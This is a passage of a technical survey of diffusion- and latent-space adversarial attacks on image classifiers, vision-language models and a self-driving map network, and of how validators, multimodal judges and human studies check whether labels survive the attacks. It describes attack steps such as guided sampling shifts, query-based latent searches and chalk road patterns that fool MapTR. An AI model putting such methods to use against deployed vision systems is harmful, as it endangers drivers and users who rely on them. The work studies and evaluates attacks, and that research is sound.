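so the most probable picture is the one a classic attack looks for, with a small distance and a small loss for the wrong class. If $d$ is squared Euclidean distance, $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a round cloud of pixel noise around the photograph.

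Zhang and colleagues replace that cloud with a distribution learned by a generative model around the original. A picture counts as close if the model assigns it a high probability, however many pixels differ, and $-\log p_{\text{dis}}$ replaces the norm as the measure of distance. Whoever trains the model decides which versions belong in the distribution. For example, rotating a digit becomes a small change if the training data include rotated copies, but otherwise remains a large one. Zhang and colleagues accept this and describe the distribution as a way to build in a subjective understanding of semantics.

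With a diffusion model as $p_{\text{dis}}$, the theory gives a rule very like AdvDiff's. Each denoising step is a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta(x_t)$ and covariance $\Sigma_\theta(x_t)$. Spread the victim distribution evenly over the $T$ steps and treat the classifier's loss as linear near the mean. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only moves its centre, so the step becomes

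$$\mathcal N\!\Big(\mu_\theta(x_t)+\tfrac{c}{T}\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t)\,g_t,\ \Sigma_\theta(x_t)\Big),$$

where $g_t$ is the direction that lowers the loss on the wrong class. The attacker runs the ordinary sampler and adds this shift every time.

Does a picture from this distribution keep its label? Suppose that a share $q$ of the pictures in $p_{\text{dis}}$ have truly become the target class and that the classifier gets those right. Suppose also that it wrongly assigns the target class to a share $e$ of the rest. If $c$ is large, the attack in effect returns only pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class, and the share of those whose true label has changed is

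$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,e}.$$

With $q=1\%$ and $e=0.5\%$, the share is 67%. Even when 99% of the pictures drawn from a learned distribution belong to the right class, an attack that uses it can return mostly pictures of the wrong class. A better classifier lowers $e$ and so raises the share. Zhao and colleagues' search had the same problem with accurate classifiers.

One way to lower $q$ is to learn something narrower than the class. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) extends the theory from one photograph to a concept, represented by a set of pictures or a generative model trained on them. The attack may then change the pose, viewpoint or background as long as the result still looks like an instance of the concept. If the concept is one particular dog and the classifier names breeds, any picture that still shows that dog has the same correct label. The extra freedom also gives the attacker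 more pictures to choose from, so only the choice of concept keeps the correct label from changing. With a concept as broad as "dogs", the attack could change the breed.

### Changing the prompt

An attacker can also leave the sampler unchanged and alter the input that guides it. *SD-NAE* (2023) starts with a prompt that names a class. Stable Diffusion converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the attack adjusts the class word's embedding until the target classifier mislabels the generated image. It computes these adjustments by passing gradients back through every sampling step.

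The attack's weakness is that it edits the class word, which was supposed to guarantee the label. An embedding that no longer means "goldfish" may produce something other than a goldfish, and the classifier would then be correct not to label it as one. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, make the related point that when gradients run through the whole sampling chain, it is hard to tell whether the result fools the classifier or the diffusion model. In their comparison, SD-NAE's images differ from unattacked ones in overall content as well as detail.

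The prompt problem is explicit in NatADiff, a more recent attack. According to Chen and colleagues, its prompt names both the true class and a chosen wrong class. The sampler then generates a new picture from noise. A picture with visible features of both classes may have no single true label, so even if it looks real, it is debatable whether the classifier made an error.

Hu and colleagues try to keep the prompt fixed and return to attacking through the sampling process. Their system, InSUR, addresses "instruction uncertainty", which arises because a sentence such as "a realistic image of a boat, specifically, a canoe" fits a huge variety of pictures. The desired picture changes during sampling, so an adjustment that fools the classifier early on can be useless later.

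1. At a noisy stage $x_t$, jump ahead to a rough version of the finished picture in one to four large steps.
2. Show that rough version to a substitute classifier, and adjust $x_t$ to make it err.
3. Take one normal sampling step, and repeat.
4. Throughout, run an unattacked copy of the same drawing process, and keep the attacked one within a fixed $\ell_2$ distance of it.

The system also weakens the text's influence near the edges of the picture, so the background can vary more. The results include fog around a castle and different lighting on a jellyfish.

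The unattacked copy, which Hu and colleagues call an exemplar, supports the label claim. They count only pairs in which the target classifier gets the exemplar right. If the exemplar shows a castle and the attacked picture is very similar, the attacked picture presumably shows a castle too. This is the norm-ball argument with a generated picture in place of the photograph, but its starting point is less secure because a classifier's approval doesn't establish what the exemplar shows. Human judges rejected many of Dunn and colleagues' BigGAN pictures that a classifier had accepted.

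Hu and colleagues also used a stricter definition of error in one of their two tests. They grouped the ImageNet classes with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier's answer fell outside the original class's group. This excludes swaps between similar classes, such as great white shark and tiger shark, which show little about an attack. The figures are averages over several ImageNet classifiers for attacks optimised on a ResNet-50.

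| Attack | Success, ordinary ImageNet classes | Success, broader groups |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| VENOM | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 31.8% |
| InSUR | 62.0% | 47.9% |

SD-NAE and InSUR both do noticeably worse on the broader groups. Some of their successes on the ordinary classes were probably confusions between closely related classes, where a small change in the object's actual species or model would also change the correct answer. The two tests use different prompts, so the difference in results doesn't measure how often that happened.

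The same paper extends the method to three-dimensional objects. It optimises each object's surface details while rendering it from random camera positions, which reduces a ResNet-50's accuracy on videos of the rotating objects from 21.5% to 2.8%. The classifier therefore failed to recognise most of the objects even before the attack.

### Shadows and wet roads

For images of roads, researchers have tried to specify the change in advance. A self-driving car may use a network that turns its camera views into a map of road edges, lane dividers and crossings. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, attack one such network, MapTR, with a system called MIRAGE. They first tried changing the embedding of the text prompt, but this tended to alter the whole scene, so they changed the latent code instead.

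MIRAGE encodes the six camera views, adds a bounded change to each code, mixes in noise and runs the last six of 20 denoising steps. It constrains the result by giving the true road layout to ControlNet, an add-on that makes a diffusion model follow a drawing. It also uses CLIP, a network that scores how well pictures match text, to steer the difference between the old and new pictures towards a phrase such as "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface". It then adjusts the codes to make MapTR miss real road edges or report ones that don't exist.

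In 100 scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset, MIRAGE cut the average number of detected boundaries by 57.7%, from 8.14 to 3.44. Pixel noise cut it by 72.0% and a printed patch by 19.2%. In another 100 scenes, MIRAGE raised the average from 9.01 to 10.89, while one of the other two attacks lowered it slightly and the other by about a fifth. Simple filtering is less effective against MIRAGE than against pixel noise. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its surroundings, restored 80.7% of the boundaries lost to pixel noise but only 35.7% of those lost to MIRAGE.

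The paper also reports that 96% of the car's planned routes had a higher cost when boundaries vanished. The patch reached 95% on the same measure with a third of the effect on detections, so this measure is a poor indicator of an attack's strength. The route crossed a real road edge in 52% of cases, which is more informative.

MIRAGE removes boundaries at least as well without a phrase naming the change. Detections fell by 57.7% without the CLIP term, 57.7% with "shadows" and 53.8% with "wet road". The phrases help a little when the aim is to add boundaries, with detections rising by 23.4% and 23.9%, against 20.9% without the CLIP term. So the text influences what the change looks like, while the latent search finds what fools MapTR. The search over mixing weights played the same role in Qiu and colleagues' face attack.

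The argument that the label is still correct rests on the ControlNet drawing, which marks where the road edges should be. The drawing is a kind of conditioning label, and the generator may not follow it exactly. This matters most when MIRAGE adds boundaries. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute its success there to its ability to draw coherent "boundary-like" features across the scene. If it draws a convincing kerb across the road, a person would see a kerb too, and MapTR would have interpreted the picture correctly. Two vision-language models judged 80–84% of the pictures realistic, compared with 96–99% of the real ones, but they would also judge a convincing kerb realistic. MIRAGE also does not require a shadow in one camera's view to continue correctly in the next.

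A small outdoor experiment gives firmer support. Team members copied the rough outlines of some MIRAGE patterns in chalk on a closed road and drove the cameras past. MapTR lost or gained road elements in the predicted direction. This evidence is firmer because the location of a real road's edges doesn't depend on any generator, and anyone there can see that a chalk pattern is not a kerb.

### Latent searches without a semantic change

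MIRAGE at least aims at a change with a name. The Latent Transfer Attack of Shaar and colleagues does not, although it searches a latent space as directly as an attack can. It uses only the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion and skips the denoising. The attack encodes a photograph, then takes 150 gradient steps that raise a substitute classifier's loss on the decoded picture. It averages the loss over random resizing and cropping so that the effect survives those operations. Every ten steps it blurs the change to the code slightly. A penalty discourages pixel changes above 16 levels out of 255:

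$$\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i\max\{|x'_i-x_i|-\epsilon,\,0\}.$$

The attack's images, made against a ResNet-50, fooled nine ImageNet networks (including that ResNet-50) 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best rival attack. Against ViT-B/16, which has a very different design, the attack succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best rival.

The attack adds a smooth, blotchy pattern, strongest on the main object, without changing hair colour, weather or anything else a person could name. The pattern is smooth because each position of the code that the decoder receives controls a patch of the picture several pixels wide, so changing the code can't easily produce fine noise. Shaar and colleagues measured the spatial frequencies of the change and found far more of it at low frequencies than with any pixel attack.

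The changes this attack makes are visible, even though they don't correspond to a named attribute. The eight participants called only 19% of its pictures original, about the same as for one of the pixel attacks and far below DiffAttack's 57%. The paper's own quality scores also suggest a visible change. The average signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels per colour value, although encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack already gives a change of about 13 levels. The penalty is supposed to limit the change to 16 levels for any value, but it is only one term in the sum that the search optimises, so the search can exceed that limit and evidently does.

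Whether a change is visible is therefore a separate question from whether it has a meaning people can name. DiffAttack makes a slight change that is hard to name, and the Latent Transfer Attack makes an obvious one that is also hard to name. InSUR's fog is easy to name, although the picture stays close to its exemplar. Calling an attack "latent" doesn't establish whether its change is visible or meaningful, or whether the picture keeps its original label. The label is uncertain for the Latent Transfer Attack because the change exceeds its intended limit, so it can't be assumed too small to matter, and participants judged whether the pictures looked modified but didn't say what they showed.

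### Attacks without access to the target

Much of the recent work concerns targets whose internals the attacker can't see. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) adapts a technique that developers use to make diffusion models produce images people like. The attacker wants an image that resembles the original and fools a classifier, but these two preferences conflict. Pursuing both at once tends to ruin the image, because that is the easiest way to fool the classifier. The method, APA, therefore first fine-tunes the diffusion model to reproduce the original image, then changes the latent code or the prompt embedding to fool a substitute classifier.

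Chen and colleagues query the target itself. They invert a photograph over the last five of 20 steps of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and, before the first step and after each one, estimate which way to move the latent code $x$. Let $S(x)$ be the logarithm of the target's confidence in its favourite wrong class. Their most effective version tries $q$ random directions $u_k$ and computes

$$\hat g=\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{S(x+\eta u_k)-S(x)}{q\,\eta}\,u_k ,$$

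so that directions that raise the confidence count for more. It then moves every entry of the code by a fixed amount according to the sign of $\hat g$. With 120 queries in each of the six rounds, a picture costs at most 720.

Two additions to the attack use the prompt. One guides the diffusion model to include some features of the class that the target classifier currently ranks second. The other searches for a small change to the original prompt's embedding that raises $S$. The results are averages over eleven ImageNet classifiers.

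| Attack | Queries to the target | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| DiffAttack | 0 | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| NatADiff | 0 | 34.3% | 66.1 |
| APA, stronger version | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Latent search | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| Latent search and changed prompt embedding | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |
| Latent search and runner-up class | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

The comparison favours the methods that query the target, since the others relied on substitutes instead. Given this, APA's 17.7% is impressive, although its FID is the worst in the table. The latent search also worked against adversarially trained networks, reducing average accuracy across four of them from 83.2% to 9.6%.

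Chen and colleagues also tested each part of the attack separately on a ResNet-50, with smaller budgets. Drawing towards the runner-up class without the latent search left the network 85.2% accurate. Accuracy was 67.9% with only the changed prompt embedding and 20.8% with only the latent search. Drawing towards the runner-up class, the part that would change what the picture shows, therefore hardly fools the network by itself. Similarly, MIRAGE's shadows did not affect how many boundaries disappeared.

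That should partly reassure anyone worried about labels. But adding the runner-up class to the latent search raises success considerably, and Chen and colleagues warn that it can introduce features of that class. The runner-up is often closely related to the true class, and a few added features can turn one kind of terrier into another. They also warn that when attacks rely on substitute models, pushing for better transfer can introduce the look of the target class. As with Qiu and colleagues' faces, strong transfer may then partly reflect a real change in what the picture shows.

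Their tests revealed a practical problem with Latent-HSJA, which stops right at the target's decision boundary. The method guarantees 100% success only before the finished pictures are saved as ordinary files, which round each colour value to one of 256 levels. After rounding, many pictures went back to their original class. The target's accuracy on the saved pictures rose from 37.9% after 360 queries to 45.2% after 7,200, because the extra queries moved the pictures closer to the originals.

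### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures are also somewhat vulnerable. Hu and colleagues made pictures of police cars, ambulances, taxis and school buses to fool a small version of CLIP, then asked other models to choose among those four words. The pictures misled LLaVA-1.5-7B 22.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 35.1%. When the method left out the jump ahead to a rough finished picture, the rates fell to 11.1% and 16.2%. Both are open models of modest size. The percentages fit a test set of only about 40 pictures, so each rate probably reflects between 4 and 13 errors.

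Results on leading commercial models come from work that uses the attack to protect privacy. Several of these models can work out where a photograph was taken from its buildings, plants and light. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by changing a photograph's latent codes during sampling. They design the change to fool GeoCLIP, a network that matches pictures to map coordinates, and hope it also fools systems the photographer can't inspect. In tests on commercial models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, guesses were off by more than 2,500 kilometres on average, and fewer than 5% were within a kilometre of the true location.

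The label here is a location, and the change to the image is meant to be imperceptible. If it is, the image still contains the evidence that a person who knows the area would use, so a wrong guess is a real mistake by the model. To hide the region or country as well, an optional tool finds telling details and replaces them with something else, such as a different texture or object. It reduces correct guesses to 0% for the region and 20% for the country. But it also removes the clues that a well-travelled person would use, so a wrong guess by the model is then reasonable.

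## Automatic checks that the true label is unchanged

Asking people what a picture shows takes time and money. A human study using Fazlija and colleagues' protocol costs about $293 per attack, while GPT-4o can rate up to 2,966 pictures for about $4.90. Many of the attacks described so far therefore rely on automatic checks.

A check may measure realism, validity or label preservation. A handwritten 5 edited into a neat 6 looks realistic and is valid, since a person can confidently name the digit, but its true label has changed. Only label preservation is relevant to whether the classifier made a mistake, and few of the checks measure it.

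### The requested class and the latent distance

The simplest check is to assume that the conditioning label is correct, which misses every picture in which the generator produced something else. Dunn and colleagues' judges rejected 28% of the unedited BigGAN pictures.

Many attacks also limit how far the latent code may move, requiring $\|z'-z\|\le\epsilon$. This keeps the true label unchanged if $\epsilon$ is smaller than the distance from $z$ to the nearest code whose picture has a different true label. But that distance varies from code to code, and finding it requires labelled pictures. In practice the limit can be weak. The diffusion attack ACA keeps its change to the latent code within a fixed norm, yet Fazlija and colleagues describe its results as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

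*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) edits latent codes to test models that answer questions about pictures, so the edits must leave the correct answer unchanged. It uses a VQGAN, an autoencoder whose latent code is a 32 by 32 grid. Each cell holds one of 8,192 learned entries, and an edit replaces the 15 most common entries in the picture with others. Duan and colleagues then use a multimodal model, Llama-4-Maverick, to check whether the correct answer has changed. When they allowed only the nearest quarter of the replacement entries, the check still confirmed about 81% of the apparent failures, much the same as without the restriction. That figure also covers edits to the text, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that closer replacements preserved the correct answer more often.

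Even a latent distance of zero does not guarantee that the true label is unchanged if the code came from inversion. According to the judge, encoding and decoding a picture without any edit changed the correct answer for 2% to 6% of pictures. However, the judge disagreed with human annotators on about 4% of a sample of these reconstructions, so its own errors could account for much of that rate.

### A second classifier or CLIP

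A second classifier $c$ gives more direct evidence, because the check $c(x')=y$ is about the class itself. CLIP can do the same job for any list of class names. It converts the picture into a list of numbers $E(x')$ and a phrase such as "a photo of a castle" into another list $T(y)$, and the check passes if

$$\frac{E(x')^\top T(y)}{\|E(x')\|\,\|T(y)\|}$$

is larger for the original class than for any other.

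A picture whose true label has changed can still pass the check if the second network relies on something that the edit left alone. If an attack turns a castle into a church but keeps the hill and the sky, a network that depends heavily on scenery may still classify the picture as a castle. The check is also less reliable if the attacker uses the second network during the search, as Song and colleagues did with their auxiliary classifier on SVHN and CelebA, because the search then favours pictures that the network gives the desired label, whether or not that label is correct.

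Duan and colleagues measured how well CLIP works as a filter. They kept an edited picture only if its CLIP similarity to the unedited one was at least 0.90. According to the judge, 86.5% of all the edits preserved the correct answer, compared with 95.4% of those that passed the filter. The filter removed about 72% of the edits that had changed the answer and 9% of those that hadn't.

This is a useful filter for ordinary edits, but changed labels are more common among the pictures that fool a classifier. In the earlier example of guided sampling, with a changed label in 1% of the generator's pictures and a classifier error on 0.5% of the rest, the share among apparent successes was 67%. If CLIP's errors are unrelated to the classifier's, a filter with these rates would lower that share to

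$$\frac{0.01\times 0.28}{0.01\times 0.28+0.99\times 0.005\times 0.91}\approx 38\%.$$

Duan and colleagues' results show the same effect. Less than 5% of the picture edits that passed the similarity filter changed the correct answer. Among the edits that passed the filter and also changed a tested model's output, the judge did not confirm 8% to 14% as failures on the two yes-or-no tasks.

CLIP also can't check every kind of label. Duan and colleagues did not use image-text similarity for open questions about a picture or for false statements about it, because the similarity doesn't reflect the correct answer.

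### LPIPS and FID

LPIPS compares two pictures by the features that a pretrained network computes from them:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot\big(\phi_l(x)_{hw}-\phi_l(x')_{hw}\big)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\phi_l(x)_{hw}$ contains the normalised features of layer $l$ at one position of a grid of height $H_l$ and width $W_l$, and the weights $w_l$ come from human judgements of similarity. Because the formula averages over positions, a small local change hardly affects the result, even when it changes the class, as when two short strokes turn a 3 into an 8. A hue shift changes every position but may not change the class.

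FID doesn't compare pictures in pairs. It summarises the features of all the real pictures by their mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, does the same for the generated ones, and computes

$$\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

FID is calculated without using labels. If an attack turned each cat image in a collection into a different one of the collection's dog images, and each dog image into a different one of its cat images, the collection would still contain the same images, so FID would be zero even though every true label had changed.

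The two measures don't track realism very reliably either. Fazlija and colleagues computed a distance similar to FID from the features of a newer network, DINOv2, and compared it with their human ratings of realism, which run from −2 to 2. Of the six attacks, *Natural Color Fool* had the best (lowest) distance, 147, and the worst human rating, −1.69. The attack that Zhang and colleagues built from a product of two distributions had the worst distance, 1,865, and the best rating, −0.52. Part of this reversal is probably an artefact of sample size, because this kind of distance tends to be higher when computed from fewer pictures, and *Natural Color Fool* succeeded on 92% of the photographs while the other attack succeeded on 8%.

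Scores for individual pictures avoid that problem, but they did little better. Of 15 such scores, including LPIPS, the best had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.46 for the hue-shift attack and at most 0.27 for any other attack.

A low LPIPS distance from a picture with a known label is still some evidence that the label is unchanged, since most slight changes don't alter the class. Hu and colleagues use LPIPS and a similar measure, MS-SSIM, to compare each attacked picture with its unattacked exemplar. They also report CLIP-IQA, which scores a picture's quality without a reference picture and so is evidence only of realism.

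### Reconstruction error and feature distance

Software engineers who test classifiers face the same problem, and they have built programs called validators to reject unusable pictures. One kind trains a VAE on the classifier's training images and accepts a new picture if the VAE can rebuild it well. In simplified form, the condition is

$$\|x'-D(E(x'))\|^2\le\tau ,$$

where $E$ and $D$ are now the VAE's encoder and decoder. The validators DAIV and SelfOracle differ mainly in how they set the threshold $\tau$. DAIV chooses the value that best separates the training images from a second, unrelated collection. SelfOracle looks only at the training images and sets $\tau$ so that it would reject a chosen small share of them.

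DeepSVDD measures distance in a learned feature space instead. It trains a network $\phi$ to map the training images into a small sphere with centre $c$ and radius $R$, and accepts a picture $x'$ if $\|\phi(x')-c\|\le R$.

These validators check whether a picture resembles the training data, as a proxy for validity. The VAE and the sphere cover all the classes together, so a 5 that has become a clear 6 passes as easily as an unchanged 5. For this reason, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used human assessors instead of such validators. Checking a generator's pictures with a VAE may also be circular, because a VAE is itself a generative model.

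### DeepNaqqal

The broadest comparison of validators with human judgement comes from Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DeepNaqqal*. DeepNaqqal is their own validator, which learns from human labels. They extended a benchmark from Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, and used only images that a classifier had misclassified. The images came from five generators:

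- DeepXplore changes the lighting or blacks out parts of a picture.
- DLFuzz adds small changes to the pixels.
- Sinvad searches the latent space of a VAE or a GAN.
- Feature Perturbations changes the values inside a generator, as Dunn and colleagues' attack does.
- DeepJanus redraws a digit from an altered outline, and doesn't work on ImageNet.

Two crowdworkers labelled each of the 500 MNIST and 500 SVHN images, all intended to show a 5, and each of the 480 ImageNet images, all intended to show a pizza. For ImageNet they could choose pizza, one of the eight classes that the classifier most often gave by mistake, "another real-world object" or "no real-world objects". Only the last answer made an image invalid. The team discarded every image on which the two workers disagreed about validity.

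DeepNaqqal starts from VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, and replaces its output layer with one that classifies images as valid or invalid. Training changes only the new layer. It uses 70% of the labelled images, plus slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies of the rarer kinds, and the rest are for testing. The three multimodal models received a written definition of validity but no examples, because examples led them to repeat the labels in them.

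The table shows how often each validator agreed with the workers. For the last column, Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal only on other images from the same GAN.

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet, all generators | ImageNet, GAN latent search only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 0.980 | 0.859 | 0.961 | 0.863 |
| DAIV (VAE) | 0.677 | 0.701 | 0.947 | 0.778 |
| SelfOracle (VAE) | 0.834 | 0.759 | 0.939 | 0.762 |
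| DeepSVDD | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.684 | 0.741 |
| LLaVA | 0.667 | 0.610 | 0.867 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o | 0.777 | 0.682 | 0.896 | 0.486 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.782 | 0.752 | 0.922 | 0.683 |

DeepNaqqal has the highest score in every column, but the ImageNet scores are less impressive because nearly all the images seem to have been valid. Two of the four ImageNet generators, DLFuzz and Feature Perturbations, produced only valid images. DAIV got all of those right, and its scores on the other two generators are also what one would expect from a validator that accepts everything. If DAIV did accept everything, about 95% of the ImageNet images were valid, and any validator could match its score of 0.947 by accepting every image. All three multimodal models scored lower than that, and DeepNaqqal scored about one point higher.

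The GAN images, which come from a latent search, are the closest to the attacks covered here, and they were also the hardest for the workers. Maryam and colleagues don't report how many images remained after the discards, but their published accuracies are possible only if 88 of the 120 GAN images did. The same calculation gives between 117 and 119 for each of the other ImageNet generators. The workers therefore seem to have disagreed on about a quarter of the GAN images and almost none of the rest. The validators were never tested on the discarded images, where an automatic check would have been most useful.

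Each test set contained about 27 of the 88 images, so DeepNaqqal's lead over DAIV amounts to two or three images per run. The lead disappeared when the team trained DeepNaqqal on the other generators and tested it on the GAN. It then scored 0.773, the same as DAIV and LLaVA, and probably the same as a validator that accepts everything. DeepNaqqal would also have no training images from a new latent-space attack unless someone first labelled some. When trained without SVHN's latent-space images, DeepNaqqal scored 0.826 on them, while DAIV, SelfOracle and DeepSVDD each scored 0.905.

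GPT-4o made the opposite mistake of rejecting valid images. If 68 of the 88 GAN images were valid, as DAIV's score suggests, GPT-4o must have rejected at least 26 images in which both workers saw a real object. The VAE validators were also too strict on the MNIST digits that DeepXplore had darkened or partly blacked out, where they agreed with people less than 20% of the time. On DLFuzz's MNIST images, GPT-5.1 agreed with people only 26% of the time, while SelfOracle always did.

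Training can work with few human labels. With a tenth of the training data, the VGG16 version of DeepNaqqal lost between 1.4 and 3.3 points, though on ImageNet this put it slightly below the score for accepting every image. *Test Input Validation for Vision based DL Systems An Active Learning Approach* (2025) describes a validator that balances accuracy against manual effort by using active learning, in which the program chooses which images people label.

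None of these scores measures whether the true label is preserved. An attack that turned a pizza into a recognisable pie would count as valid under the study's rules, and a validator would be right to accept it. The workers' answers would allow a stricter test, since "pizza" was one of the options, but the study merges every recognisable object into "valid". Results for one food and one digit may also not carry over to classes that are easier to confuse, such as two breeds of dog.

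### Multimodal models as judges

A multimodal model can in principle judge any of the three properties, depending on the question in its prompt. Fazlija and colleagues asked GPT-4o about realism. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real and between 89% and 95% of the pictures from each of four attacks as modified. It rated only 61% of ACA's pictures as modified, and 29% of those from Zhang and colleagues' attack, which people also found the most realistic. These ratings measure realism, so they don't establish whether the true label is unchanged.

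Duan and colleagues come much closer to a test of label preservation. Their judge receives the original picture and text, the correct answer and the edited version, and classifies the answer as preserved, changed or undecidable, or the input as invalid. It receives the tested model's output only in a separate later call, which checks whether that output is wrong. Nine graduate students then checked samples of the results. Two of them labelled each case, deciding on the correct answer before they saw the model's output, and a third settled disagreements.

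| Latent-space edits of pictures | Caption matching | Statements about two pictures | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues' edits (40 cases per task) | 92.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Search guided by the tested model's scores (20 cases per task) | 90% | 85% | 90% |

The figures are the share of failures confirmed by the judge that the students also considered failures. The second row matters more here because that method adapts Sinvad to search for latent codes that lower the model's confidence in the correct answer, as an attacker would. With only 20 cases per task, the true rates could be well below 85%. In some of its mistakes, the judge had missed a change to the correct answer. In samples of cases with both an edited picture and an edited text, the students agreed with 85% to 95% of the judge's rejections.

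The judge's labels were also sometimes inconsistent. In 2.8% of the cases that combined two edits, it labeled the correct answer as preserved for at least one of the single edits, then marked a model wrong for giving that answer.

The wording of the question affects the result. *Pristine Models* (2026) used a large Qwen model to decide which categories a generated picture showed, and found that asking a separate yes-or-no question about each category biased the model towards "yes". Asking "Does this still show a castle?" would therefore tend to let through pictures whose label has changed. To correct the bias, *Pristine Models* presented all the categories at once and required a reason for each one chosen. Duan and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in giving their judge the correct answer, which may bias it towards replying that nothing has changed.

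Showing the original picture for comparison could also have side effects. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), thirteen multimodal models labelled sentences as literal or figurative and were told to ignore any accompanying image. Adding an image changed about 20% of their labels, and it made little difference whether the image fitted the sentence or contradicted it. Labelling sentences is a different task, so this result is only a reason to test a judge in the exact set-up where it will be used.

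A judge can do well when it chooses from a closed list of labels. *DifFRACT* (2026) altered a diffusion model's internal features and had another Qwen model label the resulting pictures, with the unaltered picture shown alongside. In four of five experiments, the judge agreed with individual human annotators about as often as they agreed with one another. However, the researchers made these alterations to study the diffusion model and did not search for pictures that would fool a classifier.

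A judge may share the target classifier's weaknesses. Hu and colleagues' pictures of police cars and taxis, made to fool CLIP, also misled some multimodal models. If such a model served as the judge, it would mark the label as changed for a picture that people still recognise as a police car, and a successful attack would be counted as a failure. A judge that confirms the original label too readily makes the opposite error and counts an attack as successful when the picture's true label has changed and the classifier made no mistake. The two errors can partly cancel in the success rate, so a plausible rate doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right.

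## Human labelling studies

Researchers score automatic checks against human judgement, but a human study is evidence only about the question its participants answered. In many studies of semantic attacks, participants judged whether a picture looked real. Software-testing researchers ran two audits in which people judged what the pictures showed, and these people confirmed far fewer classifier errors than the classifiers' outputs alone would suggest.

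### Four questions about a picture

In the most direct design, raters see one picture and either choose a class from a list or answer that none fits. Song and colleagues used this design for digits and faces, and Poursaeed and colleagues used it for scenes. It measures both validity and label preservation, because a picture counts as valid if the rater chooses any listed class, and its true label counts as preserved if the rater chooses the original class. Without the option to answer "none", raters would have to guess a class for an unrecognisable picture, and some would guess the original one.

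The options offered to raters can affect their answers. ImageNet has too many classes to list them all, so Riccio and Tonella offered four options for images meant to show a pizza: pizza, the class the classifier had predicted, another real-world object, or no real-world object. A rater who is unsure what a reddish disc is may choose "pizza" only because it is on the list.

In another design, used by Bhattad and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues, the rater sees two pictures and picks the altered one or the more realistic one. Guessing gives a clear baseline of 50% correct. But the score depends on the picture used for comparison, since a repainted wall that is obvious beside the original photograph may go unnoticed on its own.

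Other researchers show single pictures and ask how real they look. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people to spot pictures with norm-bounded noise. Each person judged ten originals and four noisy versions of each, with noise of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255. Participants could compare versions of the same picture, which probably made the noise easier to spot. People who notice such noise can still recognise what the picture shows.

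Annotators can also judge whether two images show the same thing. For *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), five annotators voted on whether two images showed the "same item". They were to answer yes if the overall shapes roughly matched, even if accessories had appeared or disappeared, and no if one object looked excessively distorted. If they vote yes, the altered image keeps the original's label, even if the annotators couldn't have named the class. The drawback is that the original helps them recognise the object in the altered image, while the classifier receives only the altered one. It's unreasonable to expect a classifier to recognise an object that people can't recognise without the original.

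Realism ratings can't replace label checks, because an image can look fake but keep its label, or look real and lose it. Poursaeed and colleagues' workers recognised the intended scene in nearly all the style edits but took more than a quarter of them for fakes. Realistic images that lose their label are worse for an attacker's claims. Riccio and Tonella describe one generator's pictures as looking like real house numbers, so a realism study could have rated them highly, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit.

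Fazlija and colleagues make the two properties separate conditions in their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example $x'$ made from a photograph $x$:

$$o(x')=o(x),\qquad |r(x')-r(x)|\le\Delta .$$

Here $o$ is the label that human annotators most often give a picture, and $r$ is their average rating of how modified it looks. The first condition requires the most common label to stay the same, and the second allows the average ratings to differ by at most $\Delta=0.2$. The experiment tested only the second condition, with over 34,000 ratings of about 10,000 pictures. Three or four ratings per picture are plenty for comparing the averages of whole attacks, but few for deciding whether a classifier got a particular picture wrong.

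### Raters, controls and samples

A labelling study needs a control, in which the same raters label unaltered pictures. Without one, a low rate of label preservation could mean that the attack changed the label or that people couldn't read the original pictures. Song and colleagues' workers labelled real digits almost perfectly, so their rejections of generated digits are some evidence that the attack changed the label.

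Viewing time should depend on the research question. Qiu and colleagues and Bhattad and colleagues allowed two or three seconds, which suits a study of whether people notice an alteration at a glance. A labelling study shouldn't rush observers, because the true label is the one competent observers would give after looking properly. Fazlija and colleagues cite separate work on whether people with limited time misclassify images with norm-bounded perturbations, but that work concerns human vision rather than the correct label.

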